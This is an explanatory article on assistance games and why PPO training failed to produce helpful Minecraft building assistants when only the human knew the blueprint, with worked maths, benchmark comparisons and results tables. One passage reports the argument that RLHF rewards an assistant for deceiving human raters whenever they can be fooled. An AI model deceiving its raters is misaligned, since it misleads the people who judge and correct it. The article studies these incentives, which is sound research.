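# Why standard reinforcement learning can fail to train a helpful assistant when the user's goal could be almost anything

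## What does it mean to train an assistant that does not know the user's goal?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that tended to come before high reward. Usually the designers choose the goal in advance, such as winning at chess or keeping a simulated robot upright, and write the reward to match. But an assistant's goal depends on the person it helps, who may never state it explicitly.

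Suppose someone has started building a house by laying three blocks in a row. A helper can also place and remove blocks, but only the builder has the blueprint. The row could be one side of a small hut or the beginning of a long wall. The helper could extend it, add a second layer, dig out a floor behind it, or just watch. Extending the row is right for only some houses, and if a block is wrong, someone has to use another action to remove it. Watching does no damage, but it leaves the builder to do all the work.

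*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in a version of the video game Minecraft. A standard training method easily taught an agent to build a house from a blueprint it could see, but taught it almost nothing useful when only the human could see the blueprint. To explain that result, we need to state the assistant's problem precisely and understand roughly how the training method works.

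### The assistance game

The usual formal statement is the *assistance game*: a game for two players, a human H and an assistant R (for "robot"), who share one reward although only the human knows the goal that defines it. It has these parts:

- a set $S$ of states of the world, for example where every block is and where both players stand;
- a set of actions for each player, $A^H$ and $A^R$;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, where a goal $\theta$ (the literature says "reward parameters") is whatever information fixes the reward, such as a blueprint or, for a coding assistant, the tests that the finished program must pass;
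- a known probability distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$ over starting states and goals;
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which give the chance of each next state;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less.

At the start of an episode, chance picks a starting state and a goal. The human sees the goal and the assistant doesn't. At each step both players act, both receive the same reward, and the world moves on. (Versions differ on who moves when. Laidlaw and colleagues have the players act at the same moment, while in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) the robot sees the human's move before choosing its own.)

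The human and the assistant know different things, so their *policies*, the rules that give the probability of each action, take different inputs. The human's policy is $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, and the assistant's is $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$, where the history $h_t$ contains all past states and actions, plus the current state. The assistant needs the history because some evidence may be missing from the current state. For example, if the human places a block and then removes it, the current state doesn't show that this happened, but the removal is evidence against every blueprint with a block in that spot.

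Write $R_t$ for the reward that both players receive at step $t$, and $T$ for the last step. A pair of policies then has a single score, the joint expected return:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

$J$ averages over possible goals as well as over the randomness in both players' actions, so an assistant scores well by being useful on average across the houses people might want, weighted by how likely each is. $J$ has no separate reward for the assistant guessing the goal or the human revealing it. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the shared reward already gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn.

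In this notation, Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the human's policy by letting the action depend only on the current state and the goal. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. The 2016 result is slightly different: some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and *the robot's belief* about the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* therefore gives the human's optimal policy three inputs: state, belief and goal. Leaving out the belief can matter. Suppose there are four possible goals, and in each of two rounds the human presses one of two buttons that change nothing else in the world. A human who keeps track of what the assistant already believes can identify any of the four goals with a two-press code, but one who looks only at the state and the goal can't, because they face the same situation in both rounds.

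The simplification does little harm when the assistant is trained against a fixed simulated human, because the assistant sees the history anyway and a human policy with memory fits the same framework. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated humans with memory predicted real players better than those without it.

### Holding the human fixed

If the human's policy never changes, the assistant can treat the human as part of the environment, and the game becomes a problem for a single agent. This kind of problem, a sequence of decisions in which part of the state stays hidden, is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the proof of the equivalence to Shah and colleagues (2020) and call the resulting problem an *assistance POMDP*.

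The construction is short. The state of the POMDP is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The assistant sees $s$ but never sees $\theta$, which stays the same throughout an episode. Whenever the assistant acts, the fixed policy supplies the human's action, so the chance of each next state is

$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

and the expected reward is an average of the same kind. An assistant policy that maximizes $J$ against this particular human is a *best response* to it. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, offer a helpful picture of the same thing: a stack of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, all with the same states. Each episode drops the assistant into one of them without any label.

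The human's actions are the evidence about which one it is. If $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the assistant should give to goal $\theta$ at time $t$, and the physics of the world doesn't depend on the goal, then Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the builder's goal is either a hut with a three-block wall or a hall with a six-block wall, and that both are equally likely at first. The builder, who has laid three blocks, now lays a fourth in line. Someone building the hall would do that with probability 0.8, while someone building the hut would do it only by mistake, with probability 0.1. The probability of the hall therefore rises from one half to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 8/9. If a correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1, adding a fifth block now earns 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9 on average. Before the builder's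 fourth block, extending the row would have earned zero on average. A good assistant therefore waits for the fourth block before joining in, though one time in nine this sensible decision will still earn −1.

The calculation is short with two candidate houses, but with a huge number of possible goals, nobody can list all the candidates or plan ahead for every belief about them. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete even when the physical world is deterministic. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that they need exponentially growing time. But the proof relies on a human whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the episode is over, and Fern and colleagues describe such cases as pathological compared with realistic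 ones. The theorem rules out a fast exact method that works for every assistance problem, but helping with a house may still be feasible because the human reveals something about the goal with almost every block.

### Environment or partner?

The assumption that the person's policy is fixed goes back to the earliest work on this idea. Fern and colleagues used the term "assistant POMDP" in a 2007 conference paper with the same title as the 2014 article. The article renamed the model a *hidden-goal MDP* (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP with nothing hidden). In its modest examples, the goal might be a dish that someone wants to cook, or a folder that a computer user is clicking towards while the assistant offers shortcuts. The model takes the person's policy as given, even if it is not a good one.

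Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person and the assistant as players in a cooperative game, which they called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). They were criticising ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's reward function from their behaviour by assuming that they act optimally *as if alone*. But people who know that somebody is learning from them may do better by acting differently, as one of the paper's examples shows.

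A person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts out treating every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the true value is 0.52. A person acting as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that $\theta$ is above one half, so its average estimate is 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the person values the two about equally, the person's items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total value rises from 47.84 to 51.

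A best response to a fixed human can't capture gains like this unless that human already teaches. Searching for the best *pair* of policies is much harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the search to one POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, but its action space is very large because the single decision-maker must choose, at every step, what the human would do under each possible goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) notes that the number of such choices grows exponentially with the number of goals, and removes that exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information.

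The problem remains difficult even in a simplified setting. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human makes one move per round and the assistant responds. With ten goals and five actions per player, there are already $5^{10} \cdot 5^{5}$ pairs of deterministic policies, about 30 billion. The researchers prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best pair's reward in the long run.

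The Minecraft experiments avoid this by training the assistant with a fixed simulated human. So when training goes badly, the cause can't be that two learners failed to agree on a common code.

### Learning from reward alone

If exact planning is out of reach, one can instead let a neural network play many episodes and adjust it according to how they went. Policy-gradient methods do this directly. Write $w$ for the network's weights. (Papers on reinforcement learning usually write $\theta$ for these, which is a nuisance, because papers on assistance games need $\theta$ for the goal.) The quantity to improve is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

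$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the shared reward at step $k$. The commonest estimate of how to change the weights, in the form given by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is then

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid h_t)\, \hat A_t\right]$$

Nudging the weights in the direction $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid h_t)$ makes the action just taken more likely. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better things went than expected. Training makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The hat on the expectation means an average over a finite batch of recorded play.

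"Than expected" requires an expectation, and a *value function* $V(h_t)$ provides one. This is another neural network, or another output of the same one, that learns to predict the return. The simplest advantage is $\hat A_t = G_t - V(h_t)$, with $V$ serving as a *baseline*. Suppose that one action led to a return of 101 and another to 99. Without a baseline, training pushes both up, and only the small difference between the pushes carries any information. Subtract 100 and the pushes become +1 and −1. The subtraction doesn't distort the average direction, because the probabilities of all actions must sum to one:

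$$\sum_a \pi_w(a \mid h)\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid h) = \nabla_w \sum_a \pi_w(a \mid h) = 0$$

Most implementations combine observed rewards with predictions from $V$. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual method, computes one-step prediction errors $\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$ and adds them up as $\delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$ When $\lambda$ is near 1, the estimate relies mostly on observed rewards, which makes it noisy. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, it relies more on $V$, so errors in $V$ make it wrong.

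Policy gradient estimates are noisy because the return after an action includes all later rewards, even those the action did not affect. Working out which earlier action caused which later reward is the problem of *credit assignment*, and a policy gradient addresses it only by averaging. For example, the fifth block is worth 7/9 on average. If 100 further steps follow, each adding or subtracting one point for unrelated reasons, then without discounting they add random variation with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, more than twelve times the size of the effect. Reducing the standard deviation of the average to half of 7/9 would take roughly 660 recorded instances of that one decision.

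A value function used as a baseline can subtract only the part of the return that is predictable from its input. If it receives the same history as the assistant, any variation in the return that comes from the hidden goal and can't be predicted from that history stays in the advantage estimate as noise.

### PPO

Collecting play is expensive, so one would like to take several training steps on each batch. With the plain estimate above this often leads to "destructively large policy updates", as Schulman and colleagues put it. Their remedy, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), keeps track of how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data, using the ratio

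$$\rho_t(w) = \frac{\pi_w(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

and maximizes

$$L(w) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Say that an action had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Training pushes its probability up until it reaches 0.12, and after that the action adds nothing more to this round's update. With a negative advantage the push stops at 0.08. The cut-off works in one direction only. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) writes out the gradient, which shows that an action outside the range still counts if its probability has moved the *wrong* way, so that training can pull it back.

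In each round of training, several copies of the policy run in parallel for a fixed number of steps, the program computes advantages, the optimizer passes over the batch a few times, and the new policy replaces the old one. Training also improves the value function and can include an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for keeping the policy random enough to continue exploring. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the same clipped objective.

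Clipping limits the size of each step, but it doesn't make the advantage estimates more accurate or stop the policy from drifting far over many rounds. If ten rounds in a row each cut an action's probability by the full 20%, the probability falls from 10% to about 1%. The assistant then rarely tries the action, so it rarely collects evidence that might raise that probability again.

### True reward and human ratings

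Language-model developers know PPO mainly from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare or rate responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and those predictions serve as the assistant's reward. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this rewards deception whenever raters can be fooled, and that judging one response at a time gives an assistant little reason to ask a question whose benefit arrives several turns later. In an assistance game, the reward comes from $\theta$ itself, so a misplaced block loses a point whether or not the human notices it, and finding out what the human wants helps at every later step. These incentives are better, but training requires computing the reward for the true goal, which is easy when a program picked the blueprint and much harder when the goal is in a real user's head. The assistant also learns to interpret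 the *simulated* human, and may misread a real one who behaves differently. Even with the right incentives, the policy still learns from the noisy estimate $\hat g$.

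## Which Minecraft benchmarks test this, and how large is the goal space?

How much this noise matters depends on the task. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* (MBAG) to study this. They wanted goals that are numerous but structured, as people's wishes tend to be, and some kinds of help that require much more knowledge of the goal than others. The game also had to run fast enough for a university lab to train agents in it. Earlier assistance games had at most about ten goals each, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small two-dimensional grid.

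### The world and the moves

MBAG takes place in a box of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each of the 1,100 cells holds one of ten block types, including air. The human and the assistant each stand in a free cell. At every step, a player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions (including up and down), place a block of a chosen type in a chosen cell, or break the block in a chosen cell.

That makes about 12,000 possible actions: 7 for waiting and moving, 1,100 for breaking and 11,000 for placing. Laidlaw and colleagues give a figure of over 20,000. The difference is probably the action of handing a block to the other player, which adds another 11,000 entries to the network's output. Most of these actions are impossible at any given moment, because players have limited reach and can't break air. The program sets the probability of every impossible action to zero. Usually more than half of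 the actions the assistant takes are movements, which earn no reward in themselves.

An episode ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps. When a real person plays, their screen shows the blueprint as a transparent overlay on the ordinary Minecraft world. The two players can't talk to each other, so the assistant has to work out details such as where the door goes from what the human builds, breaks and leaves alone.

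The network's input also marks which player last placed or broke a block in each cell, because the grid of blocks alone would lose some of this evidence. After the human removes a block, the mark still shows that the human last changed that cell, but not what the block was or when the human removed it.

MBAG has two versions. In one, players fetch blocks from a self-refilling palette along one side of the box and can hand them to each other. In the other, both players have unlimited blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues use the unlimited version in their experiments because helping is harder there. In the palette version, an assistant can help by fetching materials even if it doesn't know what the house should look like.

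The game is a simulator written in Python and C that runs about a hundred times as fast as Minecraft. Researchers can connect it to Minecraft to watch an assistant or let a person play with one.

### Where the houses come from

The goals are houses that people built for an earlier project, *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), which released the recorded building actions for 2,586 houses, with labels for parts such as walls and roofs. Participants could build any house they liked.

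MBAG requires an empty margin of one cell on every side of the house, so a house can be at most 9 × 8 × 8 cells. Many CraftAssist houses are larger. Laidlaw and colleagues shrink a house to fit if it is no more than twice the permitted size in each dimension, and presumably discard any that are larger. They then split the houses into a training set and a test set. Each training episode uses a random house from the training set, and all evaluations use houses the assistant has never seen.

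Because these are houses rather than random heaps of blocks, an assistant can often help before it knows the details, although decorations are much harder to guess. In a video that Laidlaw and colleagues published, the human outlines a foundation, and the assistant starts digging out the inside without needing to know the height of the walls or the shape of the roof.

### How the game keeps score

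The reward depends on the *edit distance* $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current structure $s$ into the goal $\theta$. A cell adds 0 if it matches the blueprint, 1 if it is missing a block or holds one where there should be none, and 2 if it holds the wrong type of block, because someone has to break that block and then place the right one.

Laidlaw and colleagues print the reward as $d(s', \theta) - d(s, \theta)$, where $s'$ is the state after both players have acted. The next sentence of their paper gives +1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one. These can't both be right, because a correct action makes the distance *smaller*. The formula should be

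$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Suppose a blueprint has a row of three stone blocks followed by an empty cell. The first stone is in place and the other cells are empty, so the distance is 2. For simplicity, only one player changes a block at a time.

| Action | Distance afterwards | Reward as printed | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant puts stone in cell 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
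| Assistant puts stone in cell 4 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Human breaks the stone in cell 4 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Assistant puts wood in cell 3 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Human breaks the wood | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Human puts stone in cell 3 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Under the printed formula, the assistant would earn points for its two mistakes and lose a point for its only good block. The error is almost certainly in the typesetting and not in the experiments, since agents that could see the blueprint learned to build the house.

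The corrected rewards in the table add up to 2, the distance at the start. This is no coincidence. Each reward is a difference between two successive distances, so in the sum over an episode everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = d(s_1, \theta) - d(s_{T+1}, \theta)$$

Without discounting, the total depends only on how much work remains at the end. Even a perfect assistant can't raise it unless the human, working alone, would fail to finish the house within the time limit. A mistake that somebody repairs doesn't lower the total either, even though the pair in the example took six actions where two would have been enough.

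Discounting gives the assistant another reason to help. Laidlaw and colleagues train with $\gamma = 0.95$, so a block placed now counts for 1 and the same block placed 20 steps later counts for about 0.36. The assistant gains by saving the human's time because rewards then come sooner, even though there is no separate penalty for making the human work.

### What does a block of the wrong type cost?

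In the table, the assistant lost a point for putting wood where stone belonged. That follows from the definition of edit distance and from the rule in the paper's main text that an incorrect placement earns −1. But in the appendix's description of PPO training, Laidlaw and colleagues write that placing the wrong type of block in a cell that belongs to the house earns 0.

Both rules are reasonable. Counting mismatched cells, rather than the actions needed to fix them, can give the 0. Cell 3 is wrong whether it is empty or holds wood, so placing the wood doesn't change the count. Breaking the wood must then also earn 0, because if it earned +1, a player could collect unlimited points by repeatedly placing and breaking wood.

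The documentation for the published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, lists folders of recorded human play whose names include "place_wrong_reward_-1". This suggests that the reward for a wrong placement was an adjustable setting, and that the researchers set it to −1 when they processed those recordings. The PPO runs may not all have used that value. The remark in the appendix could describe an earlier setting or be a mistake.

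The difference matters for an assistant that is unsure. Say that it believes with probability $p$ that a certain empty cell should hold a block, and that if so, its best guess at the type is right with probability $q$. If every wrong placement costs a point, placing the block earns on average

$$pq - (1 - pq) = 2pq - 1$$

If a wrong type in the right place earns 0, only a block in a cell that should stay empty costs a point, and the average is

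$$pq - (1 - p) = pq + p - 1$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.4$, the first rule gives −0.28 and the second +0.26. If it considers only the immediate reward, an assistant that can see where the wall goes but not what it is made of should hold back under the first rule and build under the second. Anyone reproducing the PPO results should therefore start by establishing which rule was used, because training under the first one discourages many more of the early guesses.

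### Three measures of help

Reward is a poor summary of how useful an assistant is, because the human earns most of it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore report three other numbers, usually averaged over 1,000 episodes with test houses:

- *overall goal %*, the share of the house that is complete at the end, whoever built it;
- *human actions*, the number of times that the human placed or broke a block;
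- *assistant goal %*, the share of the house that the assistant built, which falls below zero if the assistant does more damage than good.

The baseline is the same simulated human playing alone. The simulated human in the PPO experiments, which imitates recorded players, completes 70.8% of the house with about 200 place and break actions, so an assistant has plenty of room to raise the total.

None of these numbers is enough on its own to judge an assistant. An assistant could reduce the human's actions by getting in the way, but then the overall goal % would fall. It could also leave the overall goal % unchanged and still be a great help, if the human reached the same point with half the effort. An assistant goal % of zero could mean that the assistant did nothing, or that it placed twenty good blocks and twenty bad ones. In the second case, the human may have needed extra actions to make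 repairs, so the number of human actions can help distinguish the two.

### How many houses are there?

Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at about $10^{400}$, but they don't show how they got this number. A house can occupy 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 cells, and each cell can hold any of ten types, so a simple count gives $10^{576}$ possible houses. Getting $10^{400}$ from 576 independent cells would require only about five types per cell. Perhaps they allowed for houses smaller than the maximum, or for types that rarely occur.

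The gap between the two numbers is unimportant for most purposes, even though one is $10^{176}$ times the other. Either way, there are too many goals to list one by one. Both numbers also give a misleading idea of what the assistant has to find out, because nearly all of those $10^{576}$ arrangements are random patterns that nobody would call a house, with blocks hanging in the air and each cell's material unrelated to its neighbours'.

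Suppose all $10^{576}$ arrangements were equally likely to be the goal. A block that the human places in one cell would then give no clue about any other cell, so each type would have a one in ten probability in every cell the human hasn't reached. Placing a block there would earn 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average if every wrong placement loses a point, and 0 if there is no penalty for a wrong type. Under the first rule, the best possible assistant would never place a block in such a cell. An assistant can help in MBAG only because houses have structure, which lets it predict some cells from others.

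A toy family of huts shows how much structure can do. Let the width be anything from 3 to 9 cells, the depth from 3 to 8 and the height of the walls from 2 to 6. Let the walls, the floor and the roof each have one of nine materials, and allow three roof shapes and twenty positions for the door. That makes

$$7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 9^3 \times 3 \times 20 \approx 9.2 \text{ million}$$

different huts. It sounds like a lot, but about 23 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify any one of them, compared with more than 1,900 questions for an arbitrary filling of the space. The human's first few blocks already answer several. A corner fixes where two walls meet, and a single stone in a wall is good evidence about the material of dozens of other cells. Real houses vary more than these huts do, with windows, chimneys, porches and the odd builder who changes material halfway up. But they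 vary around patterns that a network can learn.

The number of goals that come up in training is smaller still. Every training house comes from a collection of at most 2,586, so an assistant that had memorized the collection could identify the house from twelve yes-or-no answers. Memorizing wouldn't help with the test houses, which are new, so the assistant also needs to have learned what houses are generally like. The size of the goal space could therefore mean three very different numbers: $10^{400}$ or more for the arrangements that the rules allow, a couple of thousand for the houses in the training set, and something unknown in between for the houses that people might plausibly build. The last matters most to a real user, but a single count doesn't fully describe it, because some houses are much more likely than others.

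### Other building games in Minecraft

Several other projects have a computer build things in Minecraft for a person who knows the goal, and their goal spaces are also enormous. The main difference is that in all of them, someone tells the computer what to build.

The *Minecraft Dialogue Corpus*, which Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier published in 2019, records pairs of people playing a building game. An "architect" sees a target structure but can't touch the blocks. A "builder" can place and remove blocks but doesn't see the target, so the architect has to explain it by typing. According to *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (2022), which uses the data to train a computer builder, the corpus has 509 dialogues about 150 structures. The structures contain 6 to 68 blocks, with an average of 23.5, in a region of 11 × 9 × 11 cells. Even if every target had 23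 blocks, there would be about $10^{65}$ ways to choose the cells and give each block one of the six available colours.

People manage this by talking a lot. The average dialogue has 22.5 messages from the architect, or about one for every block in the target. The builder replies 8.2 times and makes 49.5 block movements, roughly twice as many as a perfect builder would need. Some of the extra movements are presumably mistakes that the builder had to undo, and others may place temporary supports. Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025) still work on the builder's side of this game. Their problem is mostly understanding language, because the builder never sees the architect place a block and so can't learn by watching.

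In CraftAssist, the source of MBAG's houses, players tell a bot what to do by text chat. Facebook AI's *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* (2019) gives the example "build a house next to the blue cube". A neural network translates the sentence into a small program, a memory module looks up where the blue cube is, and the bot moves there and starts building. Gray and colleagues define no reward function. They wanted a bot that people find useful and fun, and let the players judge whether it was.

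In *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) explain the thinking behind CraftAssist. They argue that designers should make learning easier by building the regularities of the game and its tasks into the assistant, instead of testing whether a method can discover them. In MBAG, by contrast, a network trained with PPO has to discover that walls tend to be straight and roofs tend to sit on top of them.

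IGLU (*Interactive Grounded Language Understanding*), a competition held in 2021 and 2022, uses reinforcement learning. In the 2021 edition, described in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022), the agent receives the text of a past conversation between two people and has to reproduce the structure they built. It earns +2 when its structure comes closer to the target and −2 when it moves further away. The environment in *IGLU 2022* (2022) splits the conversation into a part that gives the context and a part that defines the blocks still to add. It also runs much faster, at up to 17,000 steps per second.

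IGLU's reward is less strict about position than MBAG's, under which an otherwise correct wall loses points if it is one cell too far to the left. The 2021 IGLU environment compares the agent's structure with the target in every relative position and rotation and takes the best match. The documentation of IGLU's "silent builder" task also describes a reward that ignores where in the zone the blocks stand. An agent's first block therefore counts as progress almost anywhere, if its colour occurs in the target.

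Even when the instructions are given, *Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language* (Skrynnik, Volovikova and colleagues, 2022) separates working out what to build from building it, rather than using one network for everything. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* describes a baseline agent for the same competition with this kind of division. A language model reads the dialogue and writes out the coordinates and colour of each block. Ordinary code, with no learning in it, then turns that list into a series of subtasks, each adding or removing one block.

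In the system of Skrynnik and colleagues, a policy trained by reinforcement learning carries out these subtasks. It receives each subtask as a three-dimensional map, together with a picture of the scene, the blocks in its inventory and a compass reading. It has to walk, jump, switch to the right colour and place the block. The policy uses an extra action to report that the subtask is complete, and the system then supplies the next one. An episode ends when the structure is complete or after 500 steps. The score is $F_1$, the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's blocks that are correct and the share of the target that it built. If the target has 20 blocks and the agent places 15, of which 12 are right, the shares are 0.8 and 0.6, and $F_1$ is about 0.69.

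The policy in this system is always told which block comes next. If the language model misinterprets the dialogue, the policy may build the wrong structure without error, but it never has to decide whether a guess is good enough to act on. No human builds alongside it, so it isn't rewarded or penalized for someone else's blocks.

| Benchmark | Who knows the goal? | How does the computer find out? | Who builds? | Reinforcement learning? |
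|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft Dialogue Corpus | The architect | Typed instructions, with a chance to reply | The builder only | No, the data are recorded examples |
| CraftAssist | The player | Text chat | Player and bot | No reward function |
| IGLU | The people in a past conversation | The text of that conversation | The agent only | Yes |
| MBAG | The human player | By watching the human build | Human and assistant | Yes |

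Good results on IGLU are therefore closer to success in MBAG's easy condition, where PPO builds a house from a visible blueprint, than to success in its hard one. Of these four benchmarks, only MBAG uses reinforcement learning to train an assistant that must act while the goal is still uncertain and can infer it only from the behaviour of a partner who is building at the same time.

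## What happened when PPO was trained on the benchmark?

Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO to train assistants in MBAG, but the assistants barely helped. In tests with new houses, an assistant with memory built 0.0% of the house on average, and one without memory built 2.2%. But when the agent could see the blueprint, PPO trained it to build faster than most people.

### The training set-up

The assistant was trained alongside a simulated human, or *human model*. To create it, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player acted as the assistant. The researchers then trained a network to copy the recorded actions, a technique called *behaviour cloning*. The human model sees the blueprint and builds roughly as those people did, though more slowly. It did not change while the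 assistant learned.

PPO trained the assistant in rounds, as it usually does. In each round, 256 copies of the game ran in parallel for 64 steps and then paused, which produced 256 × 64 = 16,384 steps of play. PPO updated the assistant by going over this batch three times, and then the games resumed.

A full episode of 1,500 steps therefore spans about 23 rounds. If all the games started together, one round might cover only the building of foundations and a later one only roofs. To avoid this, the researchers gave the first episode in each game a random length.

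These settings are for the last and best PPO assistant, which had a modified reward and an additional training loss. The paper doesn't list the plain assistants' settings separately, but they were presumably the same apart from those changes.

The assistant's network is a three-dimensional version of the convolutional networks used for images. Each of its six main layers combines information from a cell and its neighbours up to two cells away. Together, the layers can carry information at least twelve cells in any direction, far enough to cross the whole box, so a wall at one end of the house can affect what the assistant does at the other end.

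The first version of the assistant also has two layers of *long short-term memory* (LSTM), which carry information from one step to the next. The second version has no LSTM layers, so it has to rely on marks in its input that show who last changed each cell.

### Almost no help

The researchers tested each assistant with the same human model in 1,000 episodes. The first row shows the human model alone.

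| Assistant | Overall goal % | Human actions | Assistant goal % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6 ± 1.0 | 203 ± 3 | 0.0 ± 0.8 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4 ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 2.2 ± 0.7 |

The assistant with memory did not save the human model any work. The pair finished slightly more of the house than the human model did alone, but the 0.8-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The assistant without memory did a little better. If a house takes 250 place and break actions, 2.2% is a net contribution of five or six actions, while the human model still needed as many actions as before.

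Removing memory improved performance, which surprised Laidlaw and colleagues. But storing evidence about the goal helps little if the network never learns in training how to use it.

According to the paper's appendix, when PPO used the ordinary shared reward, the unsuccessful assistants either moved around and waited or repeatedly placed and broke the same block. Placing a block and then breaking it leaves the house unchanged, so an assistant can do this for a whole episode and still score zero.

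The error bars suggest that this description doesn't cover everything. An assistant that never touched a block would score exactly zero in every episode, and its result would be 0.0 ± 0.0. Some of the modified PPO assistants in the appendix have just this score. The plain assistant with memory has 0.0 ± 0.8. If the ± reflects variation among the 1,000 test episodes, as seems likely, the assistant's share must have varied from episode to episode with a standard deviation of roughly 13 to 25 percentage points. (The lower figure treats ±0.8 as a 95% confidence interval, and the higher one treats it as a standard error.)

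Repeatedly placing and breaking one block can't produce that much variation, since it changes the final structure by at most one block. A few very small houses might account for some of it, because one block is a large share of each. But the assistant probably also built useful parts of some houses and damaged others, and these effects cancelled out on average. "Learned to do nothing" therefore describes its average contribution better than its behaviour in every episode.

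### PPO with the blueprint in view

To produce another kind of simulated human, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a PPO agent to build houses alone from a visible blueprint. Its results help show whether PPO can cope with MBAG's thousands of possible actions, limited reach and long episodes. The table compares the percentage of the house completed by this agent, by the imitation-based human model trained on all 18 sessions, and by real people, all building alone.

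| Builder | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Human model | 9 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| Real people | 25 | 42 | 80 | 95 |

The PPO builder completes more of the house in five minutes than real people do in twenty. The human model completes about 71% both in 20 minutes and in a full test episode, so 20 minutes probably corresponds to about 1,500 steps. At that rate, the PPO builder finishes nearly four fifths of a house in about 225 steps, including movement steps.

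This result rules out several simple explanations for the assistant's failure. PPO can learn to move into reach, choose a block type and put the block in the right cell well enough to build houses that were not in the training set. The network can also represent such a policy, since the builder uses the same basic design as the memoryless assistant.

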